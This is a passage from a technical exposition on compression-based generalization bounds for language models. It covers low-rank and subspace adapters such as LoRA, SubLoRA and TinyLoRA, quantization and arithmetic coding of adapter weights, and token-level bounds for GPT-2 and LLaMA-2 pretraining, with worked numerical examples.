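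For RoBERTa-large on MRPC, 207 coordinates at 32 bits each take 6,624 bits, which gives a penalty of 0.79 in the finite-hypothesis bound. Even if the model makes no training errors, the bound on its test error is therefore worse than the error rate of flipping a coin. The simpler estimate √(207/3,700), which ignores the number of bits per coordinate, is only 0.24. At 4 bits per coordinate the penalty would be 0.28, provided the model still worked after such coarse rounding. QQP has a hundred times as many examples, so its 774 coordinates give a penalty of only 0.15 even at 32 bits.

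Larger models need fewer coordinates, but this shortens the message only if each coordinate doesn't need more precision, and the experiments did not measure that precision. Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that checkpoints with lower intrinsic dimension had higher test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance. This fits the theory, but longer pretraining could improve all three without one causing another. The bound covers only models trained inside the subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning can move every weight independently, so the solution it finds may not have an equally short description.

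### Low-rank changes

A random subspace ignores the fact that a network's weights are arranged in matrices. LoRA uses this structure. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took the low intrinsic dimensions found by Li and Aghajanyan as a hint that the change to each matrix might also be simple, in the sense of having low rank. They write the fine-tuned matrix as

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the frozen matrix from the base model, B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension r is the rank. When an input arrives, A reduces it to r numbers, and B uses those numbers to mix r output patterns. Training chooses both what to read from the input and what to write to the output. It begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so the change is zero at first.

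A simplified transformer layer with seven weight matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, has about 117 million weights. (In real layers the matrices have several shapes.) At rank 4, LoRA trains 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 numbers per matrix, or 229,376 for the layer. At this rank, it cannot make a change that needs more than four independent patterns in one matrix. This limit often hurts performance little. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. As the rank increases, LoRA approaches the flexibility of full fine-tuning.

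LoRA was designed to save memory, but its files are still far too long for most compression bounds. Adapting two kinds of matrices in GPT-3 at rank 4 reduced the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Lowering the rank can shorten the file only so far, because even rank 1 needs 8,192 numbers for each matrix in the example layer.

### Combining low rank with a random subspace

SubLoRA removes this lower limit by generating the entries of A and B from a shorter list. Lotfi and colleagues, in their work on language models, write it as

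θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw)

The map P expands the d coordinates of w into the entries of all the thin matrices. LoRA(·) then multiplies each pair of thin matrices and adds the product to the corresponding weights. Training changes only w, while the starting weights θ₀, P, the rank and the choice of matrices to adapt stay fixed. Lotfi and colleagues used the method for pretraining, so their θ₀ was a random network. In fine-tuning, it would be the base model.

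A rough calculation shows why the combination can beat a random subspace alone. Suppose a particular change to the weights would solve the task. A random subspace with d of D dimensions captures, on average, a fraction d/D of that change, measured by squared length. With 1,000 coordinates for the example layer, that is less than a thousandth of a percent. If a rank-4 change would also solve the task, the target has only 229,376 entries, and the same 1,000 coordinates capture about 0.4 percent of it, or 512 times as much. The calculation exaggerates the advantage, since training can end at any of a vast number of solutions, but it shows why there is one. Random coordinates spread over the full matrices mostly produce changes that have no simple structure and don't help with the task.

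Combining LoRA with a random subspace gives finer control over size than LoRA alone. In the example, LoRA's parameter count changes in steps of 57,344 per layer, while d can take almost any value, so a developer can look for the point where another coordinate no longer reduces training error enough to justify the added size. In the pretraining experiments of Lotfi and colleagues, covered in the section on next-word prediction, the combination gave better guarantees than either method by itself.

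SubLoRA can't make high-rank changes, and it can reach only the low-rank changes that P happens to generate. The reachable models also no longer form a flat slice. A and B both depend on w, so their product is quadratic in w.

### Borrowing directions from the base model

In LoRA, most of the trained numbers specify directions: which patterns to read and which to write. LoRA-XS takes these from the base model instead. Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, start from the singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. They keep the r strongest parts of W₀, with output directions U, strengths Σ and input directions V, and train only a small r × r matrix R between them:

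W = W₀ + UΣRVᵀ

The receiver can compute U, Σ and V from the base model, so they add nothing to the message. At rank 4, R has 16 entries, so the example layer has 112 trained numbers, however wide its matrices are. The adapter can change how each matrix maps its four strongest input directions to its four strongest output directions, but it can't use any others. If a task depends on a direction that the base model uses only weakly, LoRA-XS can't adjust that direction at low rank.

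Bałazy and colleagues justify using directions from the base model by arguing that its weights are roughly a sum of the updates made in pretraining, and that fine-tuning updates will resemble those. This is a heuristic, and their comparison suggests that it helps only moderately. RoBERTa-large at rank 4 scored 87.5 on MRPC with directions from the base model and 85.8 with random directions. On a sentiment task, the scores were the same.

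LoRA-XS performs worse at very low rank. Averaged over six language tasks, it scored 88.7 at rank 25, with about 60,000 trained parameters, and 84.3 at rank 4, with about 1,500. Full fine-tuning scored 88.2. The parameter counts exclude the classification head, which a sender would also have to transmit, so they are not comparable with the 207 coordinates reported by Aghajanyan and colleagues. For three of the six tasks, including MRPC, Bałazy and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on a related task, and that model would have to count as the base model.

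TinyLoRA applies the idea of a random subspace once more, this time to R. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, replace R with a weighted sum of fixed random r × r matrices P₁, …, Pᵤ:

W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

TinyLoRA trains only the u weights in the vector v. The change to the model is linear in v, so this is again subspace training of the form θ₀ + Pw, but the directions come partly from the base model and partly from a seed. With u = 1, each matrix can change only along a single direction chosen before anyone saw the data, and training sets the sign and size of that change.

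With one number per matrix, a model with 32 layers like the example still needs 224 numbers, because each layer has seven matrices. Several matrices can share one vector to reduce this. In the version that Lamb and colleagues use for their shortest codes, all the matrices in a layer share a vector, but each keeps its own random P₁, …, Pᵤ. Each trained number then scales seven different changes, one per matrix, and their proportions stay fixed. With u = 1, 32 layers need 32 numbers, which their 80-bit adapter stores. If all the layers also share one number, the reachable models form a single line through the base model, and training picks a point on it.

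For the example layer, with r = 4 and u = 1, the counts are:

| Map | Change to a matrix | Trained numbers in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | anything | 117,440,512 |
| LoRA | BA | 229,376 |
| SubLoRA | BA, with entries generated by Pw | d, chosen freely |
| LoRA-XS | UΣRVᵀ | 112 |
| TinyLoRA, separate vectors | UΣ(v₁P₁)Vᵀ | 7 |
| TinyLoRA, one shared vector | UΣ(v₁P₁)Vᵀ | 1 |

Even with adapters this restricted, Morris and colleagues improved a model's performance on math problems by training only 13 numbers, as the section on reinforcement learning describes. They found that increasing the frozen rank r from 1 to 2 helped a little and going higher hurt, perhaps because a short vector is harder to train when each of its entries controls more directions. They recommend reducing u to 1 before making matrices share a vector.

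They also compared number formats for adapters under a kilobyte. At equal file size, adapters that stored each number at 32 bits did better than adapters that used 16 bits, even though they had half as many trained numbers.

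## Turning trained coordinates into a short file

Subspace training produces a list of real numbers, called coordinates, which training software usually stores at 32 bits each. Suppose the company's email sorter has 1,200 of them, which take 38,400 bits at full precision. With 40,000 emails, the complexity penalty is 0.58, so the guarantee would be vacuous even if the sorter made no training errors. The 300-byte file in the earlier example is one sixteenth as long. To make this file, the company rounds the coordinates to a few allowed values, a step called quantization, and then encodes the rounded list with a code that uses fewer bits for more common values.

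### Choosing the allowed values

The simplest choice is a uniform grid, with allowed values evenly spaced between the smallest and largest coordinates. If most coordinates lie near zero, most of the grid's values fall in ranges that contain few coordinates. K-means clustering adapts the values to where the coordinates lie. It assigns each coordinate to the nearest allowed value, moves each allowed value to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Lotfi and colleagues started from either a grid or k-means for image classifiers and used k-means for language models.

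Rounding every coordinate at once can damage the model, so both projects kept training with the rounding in place. Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when a coordinate moves slightly, but here the loss usually doesn't change, because the coordinate still rounds to the same value. The straight-through estimator gets around this. The training program keeps an unrounded copy of each coordinate, runs the model with the rounded values, and updates the unrounded copies as if there had been no rounding. Over many steps, an unrounded copy can move past the midpoint between two allowed values, which changes the value it rounds to. Training also adjusts each allowed value, using the combined gradient of the coordinates that currently round to it. Only the rounded coordinates and the final allowed values go into the file.

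Lamb and colleagues round only after training. For their smallest adapters, which have at most a few numbers per layer, they round each number to the nearest allowed value. For LoRA and LoRA-XS they use GPTQ, a method that chooses rounded values to preserve each layer's outputs on training examples, even if this moves some weights further from their original values.

### Arithmetic coding

Suppose we round each of the email adapter's 1,200 coordinates to one of five allowed values. Of these, 600 round to zero, 235 to a small positive value, 235 to a small negative value, 65 to a larger positive value, and 65 to a larger negative value. A fixed-length code needs 3 bits to distinguish five values, so the whole list takes 3,600 bits.

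Arithmetic coding turns the whole list into a single number between 0 and 1. The sender divides that interval into five segments whose lengths match the frequencies, so zero gets half the interval. The first coordinate picks out one segment. The sender divides this segment in the same proportions, the second coordinate picks out a smaller segment, and so on. After 1,200 rounds, the sender sends a binary fraction that lies inside the last segment. The receiver, who knows the frequencies, repeats the divisions and reads each coordinate from the segment that contains the fraction.

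A shorter segment takes more binary digits to pinpoint. A value with frequency p shrinks the segment by a factor of p, which costs log₂(1/p) bits. In the example, a zero costs 1 bit, a small value 2.35 bits and a large one 4.21 bits. The average cost is the entropy of the rounded values:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p) = 1.88 bits

The list of d coordinates takes at most dH bits, rounded up, plus 2. For the email adapter, that is 2,255 bits. Huffman coding, an older method that gives each value a codeword with a whole number of bits, would need 2,295. The gap widens when one value is much more common than the others. A value that appears 90 percent of the time takes 0.15 bits in an arithmetic code, but a Huffman codeword takes at least 1 bit.

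The savings on real adapters vary widely. Zhu and colleagues trained four adapters, each with 3,984 coordinates limited to five values. At 3 bits per coordinate, each adapter would take 11,952 bits. In the programming adapter, more than 80 percent of the coordinates rounded to a value near zero, so the entropy was 0.83 bits per coordinate and the coded list took 3,342 bits. The adapter for writing database queries used the five values more evenly and took 7,903 bits.

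### What else the decoder needs

The file must also include the allowed values and their frequencies, since both depend on the training data. Lotfi and colleagues spend 16 bits on each allowed value and log₂ d bits, rounded up, on each frequency. For the email adapter, the full account is:

| Item | Cost | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 rounded coordinates | dH, rounded up, plus 2 | 2,255 |
| Table of 5 allowed values | 16 each | 80 |
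| Frequencies of the 5 values | 11 each | 55 |
| Chosen configuration, out of up to 1,024 | log₂ 1,024 | 10 |
| Total | | 2,400 |

Zhu and colleagues use an adaptive code instead of sending a table of frequencies. Sender and receiver both start by treating the five values as equally common and revise their estimates after each coordinate. After n coordinates, of which nⱼ have value j, the estimated frequency of j is (nⱼ + ½)/(n + 5/2). The early estimates are poor, which adds about 24 bits over the whole list. An explicit table would take 48 bits, even without the fifth frequency, which follows from the other four.

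The number of bits needed to record the chosen configuration is the sum of the bits for each setting, each rounded up to a whole number. In their pretraining experiments, Lotfi and colleagues tried six subspace dimensions (3 bits), two LoRA ranks (1 bit), and either 11 or 17 allowed values (1 bit). They also tried three learning rates (2 bits) and eight smoothing weights (3 bits), which set how far to blend the model's predictions with a uniform guess. That makes 10 bits, or 8 without the learning rate, which the receiver doesn't need. Choosing from a short list saves bits, since recording a subspace dimension that could be any number up to the model's 124 million weights would have taken 27 bits instead of 3.

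Zhu and colleagues fix their random seed in advance and count no bits for it, while Lamb and colleagues store theirs in the file and count its bits.

Instead of using arithmetic coding, Lamb and colleagues pack the rounded numbers at a fixed width and run the result through Brotli, a general-purpose compressor. For one LoRA-XS adapter, Brotli reduced 5,376 bits to 4,480, while gzip, which earlier work on language models used, reduced them only to 5,032. For very short files, the formatting Brotli adds takes more space than the compression saves, so they keep the shorter of the packed and compressed versions and add one bit to indicate which it is.

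### Marking where the file ends

The end marker in the bound is the file's length, which the sender transmits first in one of two codes.

The Elias gamma code writes the length in binary and puts one zero in front for every digit after the first. The number 80 is 1010000 in binary, which has seven digits, so its gamma code is six zeros followed by 1010000, for a total of 13 bits. The receiver counts the six zeros before the first 1, then reads six more digits after it.

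The Elias delta code replaces the run of zeros with something shorter. It first gives the number of digits, seven, in gamma code, which is 00111. Then come the digits of 80 without the leading 1, since a binary number always starts with 1. The result, 00111 followed by 010000, takes 11 bits. For a file of C bits, the two lengths are:

gamma: 2⌊log₂ C⌋ + 1

delta: ⌊log₂ C⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ C⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1

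The brackets mean rounding down. The term 2 log C(h) in the finite-hypothesis bound is roughly the length of the gamma code in nats. For the 2,400-bit email adapter, the gamma code takes 23 bits and the delta code takes 18. The delta code saves little in every case. For a LoRA adapter of about two million bits, Lamb and colleagues report a difference of 12 bits.

### One scale for all the layers

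In very small adapters, the extra information can take up more space than the coordinates. Lamb and colleagues restrict each coordinate to a whole number multiplied by a scale s. With b bits per coordinate, the whole numbers run from −q to q, where q = 2^(b−1) − 1. At 2 bits, the allowed values are −s, 0 and s.

Their smallest adapter for a 32-layer model has one trained number per layer. At 2 bits each, the numbers take 64 bits. If every layer also has its own 16-bit scale, the scales add 512 bits, for a total of 576. This is inefficient because a scale used for only one number already stores that number's size at 16-bit precision, so the 2-bit number adds little besides the sign.

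LoRA-GT, their version of TinyLoRA, uses one scale, s, for all the layers, which cuts the total to 64 + 16 = 80 bits, not counting the seed and the bit that identifies the compressor. With 792 examples and no training errors, the Catoni-style bound falls from 41 percent to 8.4 percent. However, each layer's number has to be −s, 0 or s, so all nonzero changes have the same size.

A lot now depends on s. If it is too small, the largest coordinates exceed the largest allowed value, qs, by more than half a step, and the rounding procedure clips them to qs. The smallest scale that avoids clipping is

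s* = (largest coordinate, ignoring sign) / (q + ½)

Among scales that avoid clipping, s* has the smallest worst-case rounding error, but at 2 bits it sets every coordinate below a third of the largest one to zero. Suppose one layer's coordinate is 0.9 and the other 31 are 0.25. Then s* is 0.6, so the 0.9 becomes 0.6, the others become zero, and the squared errors add up to 2.03. A scale of 0.25 clips the 0.9 to 0.25 but keeps the other 31 exactly, and the squared errors add up to 0.42.

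At 4 bits or fewer, Lamb and colleagues therefore start at s* and try the smaller scales that their 16-bit format can represent, keeping the one with the lowest total squared error. The scale takes 16 bits whichever value they choose. Over 60 trained adapters at 2 bits, the search reduced the average relative error in the weights from 0.41 to 0.37 and clipped an average of four coordinates per adapter. At 8 bits, the search made almost no difference, so they use s*.

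The search improved the guarantee for 40 of the 60 adapters at 2 bits and worsened it for 19. It minimizes the error in the weights, but an adapter with a smaller weight error can still make more mistakes, as discussed in a later section.

### How coarsely to round

Lamb and colleagues measure the damage from rounding by the change in expected error, R(h̃) − R(h), where h is the trained model and h̃ is its rounded version. They call this change functional distortion. On the training sample, it is R̂(h̃) − R̂(h), which anyone with the data can compute. It can be negative, since rounding sometimes corrects more mistakes than it causes.

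Coarser rounding improves the guarantee when it lowers the complexity penalty by more than it raises the training error. In the 32-layer example, going from 2 bits to 4 lengthens the file from 80 to 144 bits. This raises the Hoeffding penalty by 6.2 percentage points with 792 examples, but by only 0.3 points with 300,567. For a given file, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, while there is no reason to expect the harm from rounding to shrink as the sample grows. Lamb and colleagues prove a similar square-root relationship for the Catoni-style bound.

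Across the 60 adapters, distortion on the training sample averaged 6.5 points at 2 bits and 0.4 points at 4 bits. These averages are only a rough guide because they combine datasets and adapters of different sizes. A difference of 6.1 points would make the two precisions about equally good with 792 examples and 4 bits clearly better with 300,567.

The guarantees they computed mostly follow this pattern. On average, 2 bits gave the best guarantees on the two small datasets (792 and 1,344 examples), and 4 bits gave the best on the two large ones (28,984 and 300,567). One of the five base models, Qwen3Guard-8B, did best at 2 bits even on the largest dataset. In a separate comparison, they tested the smaller Llama Guard model (about a billion weights) with 2, 3 or 4 bits and one, two or four coordinates per layer. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the best precision was 2, 3, 3 and 4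 bits, and the best number of coordinates per layer was one, one, four and four.

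## Bounds for next-word prediction

Pretraining is a harder test for a compression bound than fine-tuning because it starts from a network with random weights. The receiver can regenerate those weights from a seed, but they contain no information about language, so the message has to contain everything the model learned from its training text.

The usual score for a language model is its log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that assigns the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits on that token. Uniform guessing, which assigns equal probability to all V possible tokens, has a loss of log₂ V bits per token. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits per token, and any bound above that is vacuous.

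The finite-hypothesis bound doesn't apply directly to this loss, because the loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text are not independent draws.

### Smoothing the predictions

A model that gives zero probability to a token that then occurs has an infinite loss. Mixing the model's prediction with a uniform guess prevents this:

p_h(token) = (1 − α) p_θ(token) + α/V

Here p_θ is the network's own probability, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the uniform guess. The hypothesis is now the mixture, so the guarantee covers the smoothed predictions and not the raw ones. No token has a probability below α/V or above 1 − α + α/V. The loss therefore lies in an interval of width

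Δ = log₂( (1 − α + α/V) / (α/V) ) = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α )

With GPT-2's vocabulary, Δ is 22.2 bits at α = 0.01 and 18.8 bits at α = 0.1.

A larger α reduces Δ, which multiplies the complexity penalty, but it also takes probability away from good predictions. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the loss by at most 0.14 bits per token and reduces Δ by 3.5 bits. If the square root in the bound is 0.1, this lowers the penalty by 0.35 bits and is clearly worth doing. If the square root is 0.01, it lowers the penalty by only 0.035 bits and may make the bound worse. The best α therefore gets smaller as the training set grows relative to the message. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues kept the best of the eight values they tried.

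In their later study, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points*, Lotfi and colleagues added an output to the network that uses the preceding text to choose α for each token, and trained it to minimize the bound. The model can then smooth heavily where a confident prediction would be risky and lightly elsewhere. This lowered the bound noticeably compared with using a single α.

### Whole documents as examples

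The words of a sentence depend on one another, but two web pages picked at random from a large collection are close to independent. The first study therefore treated each document X as one example, whose loss is the log loss averaged over its L tokens:

R(h, X) = −log₂ p_h(X) / L

An average of numbers from an interval of width Δ also lies in that interval, so the finite-hypothesis bound applies with m equal to the number of documents. Each document counts once, regardless of its length.

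This solution wastes a lot of data. OpenWebText, an open re-creation of the web pages used to train GPT-2, has about 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. At α = 0.1, a penalty of 1 bit per token allows a message of about 65,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million weights, so the message can contain only one bit for every 1,900 weights.

Even computing the training error is expensive, since it means running the model over all 9 billion tokens. One can estimate it from n documents drawn at random after training. The model is fixed by then, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ₂,

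R̂(h) ≤ R̂ₙ(h) + Δ√( log(1/δ₂) / 2n )

where R̂ₙ(h) is the average loss on the subsample. The full guarantee adds this margin to the complexity penalty, and the failure probabilities of the two inequalities must sum to δ. Lotfi and colleagues give the subsample a share of δm/(n + m), which is nearly all of it. The complexity penalty gets the tiny remainder, δn/(n + m), but this adds only a few nats to a message of many thousands. With 10,000 documents, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 18.8, the margin is 0.23 bits per token, in return for evaluating one document in 800.

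### The first non-vacuous result

In the first study, Lotfi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch on OpenWebText under three different restrictions. These gave the first non-vacuous bounds for the pretraining of a language model:

| Restriction | Document-level bound, bits per token |
|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 |
| Random subspace alone | 14.59 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 |

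*Unlocking Tokens* calls the LoRA bound vacuous, but 13.09 is below the loss for random guessing. A loss of 12.12 bits corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 50,257 for a random guess.

The bounds remained non-vacuous for models of up to 849 million weights, and larger models had better bounds. More weights don't lengthen the message here, because its length depends on the number of subspace coordinates and how coarsely they are rounded. A larger model therefore gets a better bound if it fits the text better with the same number of coordinates.

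### The certified model is not the useful one

On text held back from training, the SubLoRA model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same network trained in the ordinary way. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 20 for the right token. The SubLoRA model often produced ungrammatical strings of common words. One sample in Lotfi and colleagues' paper includes "the a more be power and- by".

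The bound of 12.12 is only 1.6 bits above the SubLoRA model's loss on held-back text, so the theorem is not especially loose for this model. That loss is 6.2 bits higher than with ordinary training because the network is confined to a small subspace, and no sharper inequality about the same model could remove this gap. The result therefore guarantees generalization for a heavily restricted network, but not for the GPT-2 that people actually used. *Position* raises the same objection to compression bounds in general, and it is especially strong here because the compressed model is so much worse than the original.

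### Making each token count

*Unlocking Tokens* responded by getting more out of the data, so that the model would need less compression. There are far more tokens than documents, and a proof can count each token as a data point as long as it accounts for the dependence between tokens.

Take one fixed model h and compare, at each position in the text, its loss on the actual token with the loss one would expect if the source drew that token afresh. The difference can be positive or negative, but given the preceding text, it averages to zero. Differences with this property form a martingale difference sequence. They behave like winnings in a series of fair bets: a gambler may choose each bet in light of all the earlier results and still can't expect to gain. Azuma's inequality limits the total of such winnings in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent numbers.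 From there, the proof gives each hypothesis a share P(h)δ of the failure probability, as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

(1/m) Σ E[ −log₂ p_h(Xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ] ≤ −(1/m) Σ log₂ p_h(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) + Δ̂√( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m )

Now m is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token that occurred at position i, and Xᵢ is a fresh draw given the same preceding text. Δ̂ is the root mean square of the interval widths, which vary if α does. The usual form of Azuma's inequality needs limits on the widths that don't depend on the random text, so when the network sets α from the text, a strict proof needs a slightly different inequality, which makes the bound slightly looser. An end-of-text marker separates the documents, and the model can't use text from before the marker.

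The quantity on the left is narrower than the expected error on new text. Suppose a training document contains "The match was postponed because of" followed by "rain". The theorem concerns how well the model would do if the source completed that same phrase again, perhaps with "snow". Unlike the document-level bound, it offers no guarantee for phrases from a new document. If every context allowed only one continuation, a fresh draw would always repeat the training token, and the left side would equal the training loss.

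Lotfi and colleagues answer that most contexts allow many different continuations. They used LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, as a stand-in for the source of the text. Its predictions were often uncertain, and their average entropy was as high at position 768 of a passage as at position 128. They also estimated the left side of the inequality for four sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This correlation is weak evidence, since four models from one family tend to improve at everything with size. The entropy measurements are more persuasive, because they show that a model can't do well on fresh draws just by repeating its training text.

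The restriction to known contexts is harmless for some uses. Biologists who design antibodies often start from an existing sequence and change a few amino acids, so the contexts they care about may already be in the training data. A model with 94 million weights, trained on antibody sequences, had a bound of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

### Leaving the subspace behind

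With 9 billion tokens as examples, the message that fits into a 1-bit penalty at α = 0.1 grows from 8 kilobytes to about 9 megabytes. Lotfi and colleagues could therefore try much looser restrictions on the smallest GPT-2. They tried writing each weight matrix as a Kronecker product of two smaller ones, and they tried Monarch matrices, which are products of two block-diagonal matrices with a fixed permutation in between. They also used the published GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained in the ordinary way, with no change other than rounding its weights.

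| Model | Token-level bound, bits per token |
|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 10.49 |
| SubLoRA, improved version | 10.44 |
| Kronecker products in a random subspace | 10.02 |
| Kronecker products | 8.03 |
| LoRA, improved version | 7.85 |
| Monarch matrices | 7.65 |
| Published GPT-2, rounded | 7.61 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 |

Counting tokens lowered the SubLoRA bound from 12.12 to 10.49. That bound is close to the earlier SubLoRA model's loss on held-out text, which suggests that almost no penalty remained. Dropping the subspace then lowered the bound from 10.44 to 7.85 for LoRA and from 10.02 to 8.03 for Kronecker products. Most of the improvement came from dropping the subspace, although the new theorem kept the penalty for the longer messages tolerable.

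Fine-tuning on labeled examples doesn't have this advantage, because an email has one label however many words it contains. The adapter therefore still has to be very short, and subspace training remains useful.

How much does a guarantee of 7.6 bits mean? One comparison is with Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows the previous k tokens. Lotfi and colleagues computed token-level bounds for such tables and for versions of GPT-2 that could see only k tokens:

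| Tokens of context | Markov chain | GPT-2, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | – | 7.6 |

Tables that use more than one token of context do worse because they need to store too many counts. The rounded GPT-2 has a much better guarantee than the best table, so its guarantee must reflect more than which words tend to follow which. The SubLoRA model's guarantee of 10.49 is no better than that of a table of adjacent tokens. Even for GPT-2, going from 4 tokens of context to 1,024 improves the guarantee by only 0.3 bits, so nearly all of what the bound certifies can be achieved with 4 tokens of context.

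### Larger published models

The rounded GPT-2 writes coherent sentences, so the certified model is now close to one that people use. But rounding requires storing every weight, and the bounds get worse as models grow, even though larger models predict text better. The bound was 7.61 bits for the smallest GPT-2, 8.50 for the model with 355 million weights, and 10.47 for the one with 774 million.

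The bounds also worsened with model size for the LLaMA-2 models, which Lotfi and colleagues evaluated on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. With weights at about 2 bits each, the bounds were 4.28 bits per token for 7 billion weights, 4.52 for 13 billion and 6.14 for 70 billion, against 14.97 for random guessing. (A shorter table in the same paper gives 6.39 for the largest model, but the error rates listed with it match those of the chat version.) A rough calculation explains the trend. Seventy billion weights at 2 bits take 140 billion bits, which at α = 0.1 gives a penalty of about 3.6 bits per token, compared with about 1.2 for the 7-billion-weight model. The larger model's lower training loss offsets only a small part of this difference.

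These bounds avoid the contamination problem that affects fine-tuned models. Meta has not disclosed its training text, which may well include parts of Amber, but the bounds still hold because the message contains the whole model and the decoder contains nothing learned from data.

Meta also fine-tuned each LLaMA-2 model for dialogue, and the chat versions had worse bounds at every size. At 7 billion weights, the bound was 4.54 for the chat model and 4.28 for the original. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for dialogue hurts next-token prediction. The bounds are for loss on web text, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the chat models hold a conversation.

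### Bounds that improve with scale

Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Under this rule, a model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up 0.2 bits per training token whatever its size, so the penalty no longer has to grow with model size.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied this case with an inequality that takes account of how much the loss actually varies. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, restate the result, in nats, as

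R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

The left side is the expected loss of a smoothed version of the model, again averaged over contexts from the training text. C is the message length per training token, including a small term for the confidence level, and Σ measures the variability of the loss. The Azuma version multiplies a square root by the full width of the interval, while in this bound the large factor, ln V, multiplies only C, which is much smaller than √C when the message is short relative to the data. With GPT-2's vocabulary and C = 0.01, the new penalty is 0.25 nats plus a tenth of Σ, compared with 0.92 nats for the Azuma version at α = 0.1.

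At a fixed number of bits per weight, C stays constant as models and datasets grow in proportion. Finzi and colleagues found that the variability of the loss and the damage from rounding both decrease with scale, so larger models get better guarantees. But the penalty cannot fall below a minimum set by C. At 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is 0.14 nats, and the terms without Σ add up to 2 nats per token.

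Lowering that floor requires a message that grows more slowly than the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues train a model on samples that it generates and a second model selects, and their message records the selections instead of the weights. It takes close to 1 bit per weight for models trained at 20 tokens per weight, and less per weight as the models grow. The bounds beat those from 4-bit rounding, even though Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding would do no damage. This approach departs further from subspace methods, since training can change every weight.

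For models that predict OpenWebText one character at a time, trained on 2 billion characters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as model size grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.56. Losses per character are not comparable with losses per token, since most tokens span several characters. At 20 characters per weight, the bound for the largest of these models was 0.26 nats above its training loss. Qiu and colleagues fit a power law to the bits per weight of their five largest models and conclude that, if the trend continues, this gap will shrink toward zero. Their largest model had about a billion weights, so applying this conclusion to today's much larger models is an extrapolation.

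The old objection still applies to these results, but less strongly. The guarantee covers a student model that learned from samples chosen by a teacher, and not the teacher itself, which trained on the real text. However, the student's loss stays close to the teacher's, so the certified model is now a good language model. Nobody has produced the files, because finding the right samples would take an impractical amount of computation. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate how long the files would be. This is enough for the theorem because a prior requires only that a code exists, even if there is no fast way to write it.

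## Bounds for fine-tuned classifiers and safety judges

A network with random weights needs a long message because its receiver starts with no knowledge of language. In an appendix to *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues measured how much a pretrained starting point helps. They used SubLoRA to fine-tune two copies of GPT-2, one pretrained and one with random weights, on two tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. One was QQP, the question-matching task from the intrinsic-dimension experiments. The other was CoLA, in which the model decides whether a sequence of words is a grammatical English sentence. CoLA's examples come from books and journal articles on linguistics (*GLUE*, 2018). Both copies used rank 8 and 30,000 subspace coordinates.

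| Task | Bound, pretrained | Bound, random weights | Coin flip | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 35.27% | 71.72% | 50% | 36.9% |
| CoLA | 38.89% | 53.42% | 50% | 29.5% |

Neither message includes the starting weights, and the number of coordinates is the same, so the difference between the bounds comes from what GPT-2 learned in pretraining. The bounds are below 50 percent for both tasks when the receiver already has the pretrained weights, and vacuous otherwise. The totals don't show whether pretraining helped by lowering the training error, shortening the code, or both.

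Random guessing is a weak baseline on these tasks because the labels are unbalanced. According to the class shares in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), 70.5 percent of the CoLA training examples have the same label, as do 63.1 percent of the QQP examples. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the more common answer is therefore wrong 29.5 percent of the time on CoLA and 36.9 percent on QQP. A one-bit message is enough to specify which answer it gives, so at 95 percent confidence the finite-hypothesis bound on its error is 31.0 percent on CoLA and 37.1 percent on QQP. The bound for the fine-tuned GPT-2 is less than two points lower on QQP and almost eight points higher on CoLA. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining shortens the message or improves the fit, but the CoLA bound doesn't show that the model learned anything about grammar.

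### Thirty thousand coordinates in 3,700 bits

Lotfi and colleagues report neither the training errors nor the code lengths for these runs, but the CoLA bound limits how long the code can be. The complexity penalty can't exceed the whole bound, so with 8,551 training examples, the numerator under the square root is at most

2 × 8,551 × 0.3889² ≈ 2,587 nats

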